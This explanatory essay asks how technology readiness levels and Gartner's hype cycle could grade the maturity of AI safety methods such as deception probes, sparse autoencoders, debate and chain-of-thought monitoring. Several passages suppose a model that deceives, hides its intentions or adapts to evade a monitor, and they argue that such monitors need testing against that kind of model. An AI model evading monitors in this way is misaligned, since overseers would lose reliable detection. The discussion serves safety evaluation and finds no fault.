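# Technology readiness levels and the hype cycle as ways to state how mature an AI safety method is

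## What the two scales measure and what "mature" can mean

Technology readiness levels and the hype cycle are two ways of stating how far along a technology is. A technology readiness level, or TRL, is a grade from 1 to 9 for what engineers have demonstrated and in what environment, from basic principles at 1 to proven operation at 9. The hype cycle is a curve of public expectation, which surges, collapses and partly recovers as a technology develops. NASA devised the readiness levels for spacecraft, and the technology research company Gartner devised the hype cycle for businesses deciding what to adopt. Both have since spread to other fields. We can also ask how far along AI safety methods are, meaning the techniques meant to make an AI system safer or to show whether it is safe.

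Suppose one engineer puts sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading what goes on inside a language model, at TRL 4, and another places them in the "trough of disillusionment", the low point of Gartner's curve. These hypothetical labels do not conflict, because they describe different things. TRL 4 means that somebody has joined the working parts of the method and shown in a laboratory that they function together, which a reader could check in the test record. The trough means that people have lost interest because early trials disappointed them, which a reader could check by looking at press coverage, funding and the number of organisations still running trials. The method's reputation can fall without changing the laboratory result, and a new test can raise its TRL without anybody outside the team noticing. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) gives a similar example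 in biometrics, which already offered workable and cost-effective products in niche uses while it was still in the trough.

### Technology readiness levels

Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived the first readiness scale in 1974, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. It had seven levels, which nobody formally defined until 1989. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) explains that NASA wanted a scale because it was starting to fund technology that no particular mission had requested. Such technology could not always be proven in flight, so mission managers needed another way to judge it. Earlier handovers from research projects to missions had often failed, and those that succeeded came from projects that had brought their work close to flight readiness.

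Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen (1988) set out the readiness levels in a conference paper, which Héder dates to 1989. The top level in that version was a system validated in space. John Mankins, also at NASA, added levels 8 and 9 in the late 1980s, and the agency adopted the nine-level scale in the 1990s. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) then gave each level a description, an example and a rough indication of cost.

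NASA's early scheme had no single level that meant "ready", a feature that later users have largely dropped. Héder reports that electronic circuits could join a mission at level 5, after ground tests in a simulated environment, while a propulsion system needed level 6 and preferably level 7. The level described the evidence, and how much evidence was enough depended on a separate judgement about the component.

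The current wording comes from NASA's *NPR 7123.1D*, the agency's systems engineering rule of July 2023. The middle column below gives its definitions. The right-hand column summarizes its descriptions for software, which fit an AI safety method better than those for hardware.

| TRL | NASA's definition | What the level means for software, condensed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Scientific knowledge of the software's basic properties and mathematics |
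| 2 | Technology concept and/or application formulated | A speculative use; basic principles in code; experiments on synthetic data |
| 3 | Analytical and experimental proof-of-concept of critical function and/or characteristics | Separate components with limited functions that check the key predictions |
| 4 | Component and/or breadboard validation in a laboratory environment | Critical components that work together; a definition of the relevant environment |
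| 5 | Component and/or brassboard validated in a relevant environment | End-to-end software that performs as predicted in the relevant environment |
| 6 | System/sub-system model or prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | A prototype that works on realistic problems at full scale |
| 7 | System prototype demonstration in an operational environment | A prototype with all key functions, well integrated with operational systems |
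| 8 | Actual system completed and "flight qualified" through test and demonstration | Finished, documented software that has passed simulated operations |
| 9 | Actual system flight proven through successful mission operations | Successful operation in the real setting, with support in place |

A breadboard is a rough assembly, often built from off-the-shelf parts, that shows function only. A brassboard is closer to the final product and begins to deal with problems of scale.

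As a technology moves up this table, the tested object becomes more like the final product and the test conditions become more like real use. NASA distinguishes three kinds of test environment. A laboratory environment is used only to show that the principle works and is not meant to reproduce the conditions of use. The operational environment is where the final product will run, which for software means the operational platform. The relevant environment falls between the two. It reproduces the part of the operational environment that puts the new technology under the stresses most likely to break it, so it has to be realistic only in those respects.

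In NASA's example of a fibre-optic gyroscope, a sensor that measures rotation with light, level 3 consists of a model of the whole device and experiments on how light enters the fibre and how the detector reads it. At level 4, engineers assemble the laser, fibre and detector on a bench and measure rotation about one axis. NASA's example for level 5 is a six-metre space telescope that must work at 30 kelvin. Engineers make one-metre mirrors from several materials, test them at that temperature and extrapolate to full size. The cold makes the test environment relevant because it determines whether the mirror keeps its optical performance. Sometimes no substitute for the real setting exists. Mankins described a liquid-droplet radiator that requires a flight even for level 6, because its success depends on weightlessness, vacuum and heat acting together.

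Definitions of the same readiness level can differ. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a table from the agency's Earth science technology office, defines level 6 as a demonstration in an operational environment, whereas the systems engineering rule defines it as a demonstration in a relevant environment. The rule takes precedence when the two conflict. A reader who sees "TRL 6" without a cited definition cannot tell which demonstration took place.

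### The hype cycle

Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, introduced the hype cycle in 1995 after noticing a recurring pattern in how people received new technologies. Linden and Fenn described people moving from overenthusiasm through disillusionment to an eventual understanding of what the technology is good for. They attributed the pattern to human behaviour, which they thought stayed the same from one technology to the next. They advised companies not to invest in a technology just because it is fashionable, or ignore it just because it has fallen short of early hopes.

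Gartner still divides the curve into the same five phases, but it has renamed the first, which used to be called the "technology trigger". The table combines Gartner's current descriptions of the phases with details about products and adoption from the 2003 account.

| Phase | Expectations | Products and use |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation trigger | A breakthrough or public demonstration attracts publicity | Laboratory prototypes, usually nothing that a customer could use |
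| Peak of inflated expectations | Success stories circulate, often alongside many failures | Expensive or awkward first products; most companies hold back |
| Trough of disillusionment | Interest wanes as trials fail to deliver | Some vendors fail or merge while others improve their products |
| Slope of enlightenment | More people understand where the technology helps | Second- and third-generation products; adoption often starts well below 5 percent |
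| Plateau of productivity | The benefits are clear and widely accepted | Mainstream adoption begins, at about 30 percent of the intended users |

In the 2003 diagram of the hype cycle, the vertical axis is "visibility" and the horizontal axis is "maturity". According to the copy of Gartner's methodology in CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*, Gartner relabelled the vertical axis "expectations" in 2009 because bad press can keep a technology highly visible while it is in the trough. The new label fits the phases better and makes clear that the curve's height represents what the market believes a technology will be worth, which may be too high or too low.

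### Five safety methods

Neither scale was designed with AI safety in mind. Of the five methods discussed below, two belong to interpretability, which tries to explain or detect what a model is doing from its internal workings. The other three are oversight methods, which help people, or AI systems acting for them, judge and correct a model's behaviour. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue of the field, lists recent work on sparse autoencoders, debate and monitoring models' written reasoning.

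A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations. Each number usually helps represent many different ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rewrite those activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. People can often name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it, such as passages about a particular city or passages containing coding errors.

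A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one property in a model's activations. To build a probe for deception, researchers collect examples of a model being honest and being deceptive, then train the classifier to tell them apart. They must choose the property in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels.

Training on human feedback starts with people choosing which of a model's answers they prefer. Usually, a second model then learns to predict those preferences, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

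Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which is oversight for tasks that a human judge cannot check unaided. Two AI models argue for competing answers and point out flaws in each other's case, and a judge who knows less than either decides between them. The proposal relies on the hope that, against a capable opponent, a lie is harder to defend than the truth.

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or, more often, another model checks these steps for signs of harmful intentions or cheating. The method depends on the steps at least partly reflecting how the model reaches its answer.

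### Five things that readers hear in "mature"

Mankins introduced TRLs to assess and compare the maturity of technologies, and Gartner presents its hype cycles as a picture of "maturity and adoption". In ordinary use, "mature" can mean at least five different things, which the table spells out for a probe meant to detect deception.

| "Mature" as | The claim about the probe | Do TRLs track it? | Does the hype cycle claim to track it? |
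|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | It has worked in a documented test under stated conditions | Yes, this is what the grade records | Only loosely, through prototypes and product generations |
| Effective | It catches enough deception, with few enough false alarms | In part | In part, late in the curve |
| Robust | It still works on a changed model, or on one that tries to evade it | In part | No |
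| Widely used | Many developers run it | No | Yes, most clearly at the plateau |
| Well regarded | Researchers, funders and the press expect much of it | No | Yes, this is the vertical axis |

Readiness levels apply most directly to the first row. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering handbook, describes a TRL as basically a "performance history". Effectiveness comes in only through the success criteria, which at levels 4 to 7 require documented test results that agree with the designers' predictions. If the designers of a deception probe predict that it will catch half of all deceptive answers, and it does, the test meets that criterion, although half may be far too few for the purpose. GAO's *TRA Guide*, the US Government Accountability Office's manual for readiness assessments, states that an assessment evaluates how mature a technology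 is and does not establish whether a system will reach its performance goals. A safety team deciding what to rely on needs to know whether a method is usable, meaning good enough for a stated decision, on a stated model, at a known error rate and cost, and a level alone specifies none of these.

Technology readiness levels partly cover robustness, because a relevant environment must stress the technology. But the stresses in NASA's examples are things like cold, vacuum and launch vibration, and none of the nine definitions includes an opponent who learns how the test works and adapts to it. That omission matters little for a telescope mirror, but it matters a good deal for a probe or a monitor, whose target may be a model that is hiding something. The handbook does partly address change, since a proven technology that moves to a new design and environment loses its level 9, at least until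 further testing.

The readiness scale does not measure how widely a technology is used. NASA's examples of level 9, the top level, include a single instrument, the Hubble Space Telescope. A safety method could in principle reach level 9 if one company had run it successfully in its own operations, even if no other company used it.

A method's position on the hype cycle is harder to interpret, because the curve mixes several quantities. Linden and Fenn held that it charts maturity and also reflects "human attitudes to technology". They attributed the first part of the curve to media speculation and the second to gains in performance and adoption. Placing a method at the peak therefore mostly describes how people talk about it. If a method is placed on the plateau, the claim is also that many organisations use it and have found real benefits. That is a claim about effectiveness, but it has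 no stated threshold or test. None of the phase descriptions requires testing against evasion, so a method on the plateau may or may not hold up against a model that is trying to defeat it.

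## The case for grading by demonstrated evidence

The main argument for readiness levels is that anyone who doubts a claimed level can ask to see the test report. NASA holds that engineers have to establish "what was demonstrated and under what conditions it was demonstrated", and it rejects the objection that levels are too hard to determine and mean little. If a team claims level 5 for a deception probe, a sceptic can ask which model the team tested, what examples it used, how closely those examples resembled real use and what the results were. A team that cannot answer has not earned the level. If the team had only called the probe "promising", the sceptic would have had no particular document to ask for.

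GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), which draws on advice from more than 180 experts, requires the written report to cite the test documents behind each rating, down to the chapter or page. New evidence can also count against a technology. On one US environmental satellite programme, a critical technology proved less mature after the contractor ran more verification tests.

### How an assessment works

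GAO's procedure has five steps: plan the assessment and choose the team, identify the critical technologies, evaluate them, write the report, and use the findings. In a hypothetical example, a company wants to monitor its deployed language model for deception. Software copies activations from the running model, a probe scores them, and a review queue passes suspicious answers to human staff.

Assessors rate only critical technologies, which are those that are new or used in a new way and that the system needs to meet its performance requirements on time and on budget. GAO offers two lists of questions to help identify them. The technical list covers questions such as whether the technology is new, whether it has been modified and whether it could interfere with neighbouring systems. The programme list covers whether it directly affects a required function, and whether gaps in understanding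 could affect cost, schedule or performance. A technology with at least one "yes" on each list is a candidate. In the example, all three parts qualify, but the ordinary disks that store the logs do not. A probe already proven on an earlier model would still qualify, because the new model is a new environment.

Omitting a technology at this step is a serious mistake, because rating the others carefully cannot make up for it. The US Navy left several technologies off the list when it assessed its Columbia-class submarine in 2015, and GAO concluded that the Navy had understated the programme's technical risk. GAO therefore wants assessors to work from a full breakdown of the product and record why they excluded any technologies.

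Next, the assessors agree on terms. "Breadboard" comes from electrical engineering, and people in other fields use it differently. NASA advises teams to agree on definitions at the start and keep to them. The assessors also need to define a relevant environment for each critical technology. For information technology, GAO includes the "nature of the cyber adversary" and the methods of attack in that environment. This partly makes up for the nine level definitions, which don't mention an adversary. For a deception probe, assessors could include a model that tries to evade detection in the relevant environment, and withhold level 5 until the probe had been tested against it.

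Assessors rate each part by what the developers have built, at what scale, and where they tested it. NASA sets out the answers in a grid. The grid below applies NASA's software descriptions to the invented system.

| Part | What the company has built | Scale | Where the company tested it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A classifier with limited functions | One small model | Researchers' own prompts, in a laboratory | 3 |
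| Activation software | An end-to-end prototype | The full-size model | Recorded user traffic | 6 |
| Review queue | A prototype with all key functions | Full staff | The live service | 7 |

The whole system can be rated no higher than its least mature part, which is at level 3. A smooth review queue is of little use if the probe sends it the wrong answers. The company has also never run the three parts together. In that case, NASA rates the system lower than its parts, and engineers judge how much lower based on how complex the integration is.

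GAO expects more evidence at higher readiness levels. For software at level 4, a standalone prototype that solves a synthetic full-scale problem may be enough. At level 6, developers need a prototype close to its final configuration, including its data and security interfaces, and an analysis of how the test environment differs from the real one. At level 7, they must have measured the critical properties against requirements in the operational environment. GAO also wants tests repeated enough times, with consistent results, to reach statistical significance.

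For a major decision, GAO recommends a team of three to five experts from outside the programme who have signed statements of independence. The experts interview the people who ran the tests and check that the tested object and the test environment were suitable. If the evidence falls short, they can ask for more or decline to assign a level. A programme manager who disagrees with a rating can attach a written dissent with evidence, and the decision makers see both the rating and the dissent. These precautions guard against biased ratings. GAO reports that contractors tend to be optimistic before they win a contract, and relays anecdotal accounts of managers who influenced ratings to protect a budget or a schedule.

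### Why the gate is at level 6 or 7

Organisations often set a minimum level that a technology must reach before they commit serious money to a product. GAO recommends level 7 at the start of system development, but accepts level 6 where testing in the real setting is impractical, as in space. US law, as GAO described it in 2020, required technologies in major defence programmes to have been demonstrated in a relevant environment, which corresponds to level 6. An official had to certify this after an independent review. The official could waive the requirement on national security grounds, but had to explain the waiver to Congress in writing.

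The gate is placed here because failures and delays do more harm after it. GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) describes research organisations as places where failed tests and delays are normal and fairly cheap. After product launch, a large engineering workforce depends on the result. Industry experts told GAO that solving a problem before product development yields a tenfold saving over solving it after launch. A manager who discovers the problem late may also be unable to wait. In defence programmes, asking for another year could endanger the next phase's funding, so managers had a reason to proceed with technology that was not ready.

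Once a prototype has passed the tests for level 6 or 7, the remaining effort can go mainly into integration and product design rather than into finding out whether the technology works. The threshold depends on when an organisation commits. Most of the leading commercial firms that GAO studied committed late and required the equivalent of level 8. The Air Force Research Laboratory accepted level 6 for an early phase of a weapons programme and level 7 for full engineering development.

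Experienced users told GAO that a level below these thresholds could be acceptable when a programme had ample time and money, and that a higher one might be necessary when the whole product depended on the technology. By the same reasoning, a deception monitor that is a model's only safeguard should have to meet a higher threshold than one of several independent safeguards.

### Whether waiting for maturity helps

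For the 1999 report, GAO examined 23 technologies from commercial firms and defence programmes. It visited six firms known for developing advanced products quickly, and studied technologies from two of them, Ford and Hughes, in detail. The other 19 technologies came from five weapons programmes, some of which were troubled. The technologies' own managers judged which readiness level each had reached when it entered a product or programme. GAO could report cost and schedule results for four products.

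| Product | Levels of key technologies at launch | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour submunition | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8, 8 | None | None |

The pattern does not show how much of the overrun came from immature technology. GAO had chosen the firms for their success, and the managers rated their technologies after they knew about later difficulties. GAO also took the commercial readiness levels at the start of product development and the military ones at programme launch, which usually came years earlier, so a defence programme would tend to look less mature even if its engineers were equally careful. Weapons are also often more complex than cars, and GAO acknowledged that changes in scope, funding and pace contributed to the Comanche's troubles.

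The comparison between technologies within the Comanche programme is more persuasive, because they shared the same Army, aircraft and budget process. The rotor and engine entered at level 5 and caused few of the cost and schedule problems. The integrated avionics and the infrared sensor entered at level 3. About ten years later neither had advanced past level 5, and problems with them contributed to the overruns. Even here, the less mature technologies may have been the harder ones. The Army had included them because it could not otherwise meet its requirements for weight, cost and performance.

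Future Combat Systems, the US Army's plan for 14 weapon systems joined by an information network, is a larger example. In March 2008, GAO reported that 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. By then the programme had used five years and $12 billion, half of its development schedule and budget. GAO dates its cancellation to 2011. Decision makers therefore had a specific warning three years earlier, which they could check technology by technology. The count does not show that immaturity alone ended the programme, because GAO also blames the acquisition strategy, the cost and weak oversight, and nobody can observe how the programme would have fared with mature technologies.

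A broader comparison supports this. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) cites a study of 62 US defence programmes. Those that had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished almost on time and on budget. The others averaged 32 percent growth in development costs and a delay of 20 months. This evidence depends less on the choice of a few famous failures, although ambitious programmes may be both less mature and harder to manage.

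Olechowski and colleagues also cite work by Azizian, Sarkani and Mazzuchi, who found no significant correlation between conducting a formal readiness assessment and better system quality or programme performance. The two results are compatible, because a programme can benefit from using mature technology without benefiting from a review whose findings its managers already know or ignore. The evidence therefore supports waiting for demonstrated maturity more strongly than it supports the assessment procedure. An AI company that grades its safety methods but releases the model regardless of the grades should not expect the gains that GAO observed in firms that were willing to wait.

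### Risk and the arithmetic of levels

A level records past tests, but many readers want a forecast. GAO's 2020 guide states that an assessment does not measure or assign a risk level. Two methods at level 4 may have very different prospects, since one may need only a larger test while the other needs a discovery. Yet in 1999 GAO described low levels as a high risk for product launch. Both statements can be true if the risk depends on the decision being made. A level 4 probe is a normal research project, but making a product launch depend on it is dangerous.

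NASA's answer is a second assessment, the "advancement degree of difficulty", which estimates what it would take to reach the next level. As GAO describes it, the assessment covers what work is needed, how much it would cost, how long it would take and how likely it is that the work cannot be done. This is a fair reply, but it means that somebody deciding which safety research to fund needs more than the level. A high level also doesn't show that a product is worth having. Ford's Jaguar team rejected a night vision system at level 8 because it missed its cost target.

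Averaging readiness levels is also misleading because the levels are ordinal, which means they rank technologies without measuring the distance between them. GAO notes that the step from 3 to 4 may take a different amount of effort from the step from 6 to 7, but an average treats all steps as equal. The invented monitoring system, with parts at levels 3, 6 and 7, would average 5.3. That would suggest a system validated in a relevant environment, although its probe has never been tested outside the laboratory.

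Ranking systems by their average level has another problem, which is that relabeling the levels can reverse the ranking. Suppose system A has parts at levels 2 and 9, averaging 5.5, and system B has both parts at level 5, averaging 5. If the nine levels are relabeled, in the same order, as 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, A's average becomes 7 and B's becomes 8, so B moves ahead without any new test. Comparing each system's weakest part avoids this problem, because A's weakest part ranks below B's under any labels that preserve the order.

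GAO assigns a group of technologies the lowest level among them, not the average. Sauser and colleagues instead calculate a "system readiness level" between 0 and 1 from the levels of the parts and of the connections between them, as Olechowski and colleagues describe. Jimenez and Mavris object to the averaging this involves and would build integration into the description of each level. GAO's rule doesn't show how many parts are immature, because a system with one part at level 2 gets the same grade as a system with ten such parts. Assessors should therefore publish the level of each part alongside the grade for the whole.

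### Judgement and diluted definitions

Even with agreed terms, assessors have to decide whether an object is close enough to the final product to count as a prototype, or whether a test was realistic enough to count as relevant. NASA admits that these judgements are unavoidable. It asks assessors to record the object's form, fit and function, meaning roughly its shape, how it connects to its surroundings and what it does. Readers can then see why the assessors called it a prototype, and can disagree.

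Readiness levels are harder to assign to software. GAO observes that assessors can often judge embedded software through demonstrations of the hardware around it, whereas standalone software has no physical properties to observe. The experts GAO consulted wanted better descriptions of the evidence software needs at each level, and a software engineer on every team that assesses it. Probes and monitors are standalone software, so they are among the harder cases.

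Héder also argues that the scale became less precise as it spread. When the European Union adopted it for Horizon 2020, its research funding programme, the levels had to cover everything from nanotechnology to information technology. The EU version dropped NASA's separate thresholds for different components. It also dropped a deliberate overlap between research programmes, in which basic work covered levels 1 to 4 and more focused work covered levels 3 to 7. Héder contrasts that overlap with later uses of the scale that draw a strict line between funding schemes at a particular level. He expects that without guides for each discipline, the scale will cause confusion and be abused by applicants who want EU money.

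Other European sources partly support this. EURAXESS, an EU service for researchers, describes the level as "self-declared". A self-declared level lacks the outside check that GAO considers essential for major decisions. EURAXESS also notes that the level may differ between sectors. Its pharmaceutical version places preclinical studies within levels 1 to 4 and an application to test a new drug in people at level 5. *The TRL Scale as a R&I Policy Tool*, from EARTO, an association of European research organisations, adds that the scale doesn't show how later work typically sends developers back to earlier questions.

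Héder criticizes using the scale without adapting it to each discipline, a step he considers essential. He had no quantitative data on the effects in Europe, because hardly any of the projects required to use the levels had finished when he wrote. His account is good evidence that definitions loosened, but much weaker evidence that this led to worse funding decisions. His criticism counts against borrowing the nine labels for AI safety without saying what a relevant environment is for a probe or a debate. Several groups have adapted the scale for AI.

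Even organisations with written procedures have trouble using the levels. For a 2015 study, Olechowski and colleagues interviewed 19 people at seven organisations, including NASA, BP, Bombardier and Google, about how they used them. They identified 15 challenges, including integration, backup plans, the effort needed to progress, and the subjectivity and imprecision of the ratings. Integration came up in several industries. An engineer at Alstom said that a technology was not ready unless it worked with what surrounded it, but the company had not managed to write this into its procedure. An oil and gas consultant described assessors who rated each component separately, after which two pieces of equipment did not match.

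NASA's lower rating for parts that nobody has integrated should catch such cases, but the interviews suggest that assessors elsewhere often skip that step. The interviews cannot show how often, because the researchers chose the organisations for variety and set out to identify problems rather than count them. The interviewees, even those at Google, develop hardware, so the study is only indirect evidence about software such as AI monitors.

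### Do raters agree?

If a level depends on evidence, two competent teams with the same test reports should usually assign the same level. A direct test would be to give several teams identical files and count how often their ratings match. GAO's 1999 comparison could not test this, because each technology's own managers rated it. Olechowski and colleagues interviewed people about their experience with the scale and did not compare separate ratings of the same technology.

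*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives some idea of how much AI safety experts differ on a related task. In the study, experienced researchers judged proposals for AI safety experiments written by a language model. Four researchers independently scored each set of proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study estimated agreement by comparing one pair's preferences with the other pair's, so two people who had merely persuaded each other would not raise the figure.

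Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53 percent of the time on which of two proposals was better, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent among judgements they made after discussion and with strong confidence. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated agreement at 77 percent. Part of this rise comes from leaving out close or uncertain cases, so the figures do not show that discussion alone made the researchers agree. The best AI model in the study matched the researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time.

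These researchers were judging how good an idea was, not how mature a method was. They sometimes disagreed about how well a technique would work, which nobody can look up. A reader can at least check whether a test took place and on which model, which is a reason to grade methods by completed tests rather than by promise. But readiness ratings still require some forecasting. To decide that a test environment is relevant to a deceptive model, assessors must predict how such a model would behave, and they may disagree about that as much as the researchers did.

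The researchers also worked under different conditions from a readiness team. A reader who commented on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that they had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. A readiness team would have test records to examine, and GAO allows several days to several weeks for the report alone. With that much time, assessors could at least eliminate the simpler disagreements that Baig and colleagues found in the transcripts, such as those caused by misreading a proposal.

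## The case for describing expectations, and whether the hype cycle is real

A readiness team can ignore press coverage because it works from test records, but most people who decide what to buy or fund encounter that coverage, and other people's enthusiasm, long before they see any test records. Gartner based its case for the hype cycle on two mistakes these people make. They follow the crowd into a technology too early, and they drop it after bad trials, just as its makers are fixing the faults. Linden and Fenn thought a company could avoid both if it recognized the current mood as a passing phase. Gartner now lists four errors that its charts should help prevent: adopting too early, giving up too soon, adopting too late and hanging on too long.

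This argument holds even if public opinion is inaccurate, as long as it is wrong in a known direction. A thermometer that always reads three degrees high is still useful to somebody who knows about the error. On the hype cycle, though, the direction changes, because people expect too much at the peak and too little in the trough. A reader has to know the phase to correct for the error, and the phases can look alike at the time. High expectations may be a peak, the early part of a much longer rise, or deserved, while low expectations may come before a recovery or be correct. The value of the curve therefore depends on how regularly technologies follow it.

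Linden and Fenn saw the hype cycle's main use inside companies, where technology planners often give advice that contradicts the news. At the peak, planners can use the chart to explain why they would wait unless the technology is strategically important. In the trough, they can use it to explain why colleagues should start looking at a technology the press has dismissed, since solid products and practical experience are beginning to appear. The advice also depends on a company's appetite for risk. Linden and Fenn sorted companies into aggressive, moderate and conservative adopters, and told even the aggressive ones to be selective before the trough.

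*Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of an academic book on hype in the digital economy, traces how the chart began as a warning to buyers and later became a tool for timing investments. To get ahead of its competitors, a company might look for technologies that are just leaving the trough. This strategy makes sense only if enough technologies recover, whereas caution at the peak makes sense if many fashionable technologies disappoint people, whatever happens to them afterwards.

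### How Gartner places a technology

Gartner's analysts place a technology on the hype cycle by consensus, after assessing both the hype around it and its maturity. Linden and Fenn explained that the position mostly follows the hype early on, when nobody knows much about performance, and that evidence about performance and adoption counts for more later.

Each technology on a hype cycle chart usually has its own analyst, who must defend its placement to colleagues, and dozens may join the debate. The analysts draw on vendor briefings, conversations with clients, market forecasts, press coverage and search trends, but they have no formula for turning this material into a position. The debate can restrain an analyst who has grown too fond of a technology. However, a sceptic can ask for the test report behind a claimed readiness level, while an outsider has no equivalent document for a position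 on the chart.

Linden and Fenn did publish market signs for each phase, which the table summarizes.

| Phase | Vendors and investors | Press | Adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Research groups with prototypes; perhaps some early venture funding | A first burst of publicity | Almost none |
| Peak | Start-ups multiply; early investors consider selling | Enthusiasm, then the first bad publicity | A few aggressive companies run pilots |
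| Trough | Vendors fail or merge; later investors can buy in cheaply | Little coverage apart from cautionary tales | Under 5 percent |
| Slope | Vendors raise money for marketing and sales | Sometimes a second, smaller peak | Often well under 5 percent at first, rising towards 30 percent |
| Plateau | Several suppliers, plus a market in related products | Coverage eventually shrinks to specialist magazines | About 30 percent, and rising fast |

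The percentages are shares of a technology's target audience, which may be very small for an AI safety method. Suppose only six companies train models capable enough to need a certain monitor. Adoption would rise from zero to 17 percent with the first company and to 33 percent with the second. The monitor would skip the early phases and reach the plateau with its second user if adoption figures were the only criterion.

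The height of the curve also needs care. Linden and Fenn drew each technology on its own scale, so two technologies at the peak may not be equally famous. Their example was mesh networks, which relay wireless signals between devices and mattered mainly to network providers. Even at its peak, such a technology may receive less attention than web services or video on demand.

### What the exceptions leave to test

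According to Linden and Fenn, a "normal" technology takes five to eight years to pass through the cycle, but they allowed for many exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies such as text messaging take only two to four years and skip the peak and the trough. "Long-fuse" technologies take one or two decades. A "phoenix" goes through enthusiasm and disillusionment repeatedly. A "ghost" basically works but attracts too few users, so it stays in the trough, and an "extinct" technology gives way to a competitor before it reaches the plateau. Others merge, split, shrink to a niche or become part of other products.

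With all these exceptions, almost any technology's history fits the hype cycle. The categories also overlap. Linden and Fenn listed artificial intelligence as both a long-fuse technology and a phoenix, and they counted some AI techniques of the 1980s, such as expert systems, among the technologies reduced to niches. In 2003 they listed video on demand as a ghost, and it is now an ordinary way to watch television. This does not contradict their scheme, because they said that ghosts might return.

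The hype cycle becomes testable again once someone specifies how often it occurs. Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies would inevitably go through overenthusiasm and then disillusionment, and researchers can check this by counting how many do. Researchers can also test whether analysts can predict which path a technology will take. Linden and Fenn listed ease of use, strong vendors and reliance on existing infrastructure as signs of a fast track, and scarce skills, regulatory obstacles and a need for new infrastructure as signs of a long fuse. But they conceded that the fastest technologies are hard to spot early. Published tests have mostly examined whether the pattern occurs at all.

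### Tests against Gartner's own charts

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined Gartner's energy and utility charts from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of these (tidal power, solar panels and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it), they compared the hype cycle with counts of news articles and search requests. They strongly criticized Gartner's approach and urged the company to base it on a mathematical model, so that analysts could use measurements instead of relying on judgment.

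Article and search counts are a fair check on the early part of the curve, where a technology's position depends mostly on attention. They are a weaker check on the trough, because a technology's failure can also attract many articles. Three technologies from one industry also cannot show how common the pattern is.

In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Dedehayir and Steinert looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and found inconsistencies in its reports. They suggested keeping the useful observation that expectations can peak, fall and recover, and adding it to existing models of technology life cycles without assuming the whole Gartner curve. Their paper shares an author with the 2010 study and also uses Gartner's records, so it is not a fully independent check on the earlier criticism.

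Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed two decades of Gartner's emerging-technologies charts after finding no one else who had. His *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) begins with the first chart, from 1995. One entry, object-oriented programming, later became so common that people stopped noticing it. Another, emergent computing, disappeared from public view. Speech recognition looked nearly finished but took decades longer to mature.

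David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of blockchain promotion, quotes Mullany's conclusion that the median technology does not follow the hype cycle. Mullany attributed the curve's appeal to people unconsciously improving their recollection of past predictions and remembering the technologies that succeeded, which still surround them, better than those that failed. Gerard adds that smartphones appeared on the slope in 2006 without ever having appeared at the peak.

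The most specific figures come from The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), which extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's placements and some calculations of its own. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover. Railways and the internet completed the cycle. Cloud computing, solar power and social media grew without a comparable bust, while carbon nanotubes and 3D printers for the home boomed but have not come back in the same way.

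These two estimates together imply roughly how many technologies fall into the trough. If 20 technologies in 100 complete the cycle, and four in ten of those that fall recover, then about 50 must fall, because 20 divided by 0.4 is 50. Of those 50, 20 recover and 30 do not, while the other 50 technologies take some different path. This calculation assumes that every technology that recovers also reaches wide adoption, and its inputs are loose estimates. Still, it suggests that about half of technologies fall into the trough, fewer than the "most" that Linden and Fenn expected, and that a technology in the trough is more likely to stay there than to recover.

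Figures derived from Gartner's charts probably overstate how common hype cycles are among technologies in general. The emerging-technologies chart is a small selection from the more than 2,000 technologies and frameworks that Gartner (2024) profiles each year. Analysts choose entries that they think clients must know about, which probably favours technologies that people are already excited about. This bias makes the low share that completes the cycle more striking.

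Gartner has limited how long a technology may stay on a chart to about three years, to make room for new ones. A technology that disappears may only have reached that limit, in which case counting it as a failure would overstate the failure rate. Analysts are also reluctant to move a technology backwards, so the charts may hide some second falls, although they did move two AI categories back in 2024. The Economist does not list the technologies it counted or explain how it classified them. It quotes Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, who warns that data about moods can hardly support definitive claims.

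Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025), in *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?*, reviewed the academic literature and found that it differs from the common industry view. They report flaws in Gartner's method and in how it gathers information, and think the curve oversimplifies complex events, though they also see some benefits. Because a review repeats earlier criticism, the number of critical papers overstates the amount of separate evidence. Still, none of these studies found that most technologies complete the cycle, and the available counts indicate that only a minority do.

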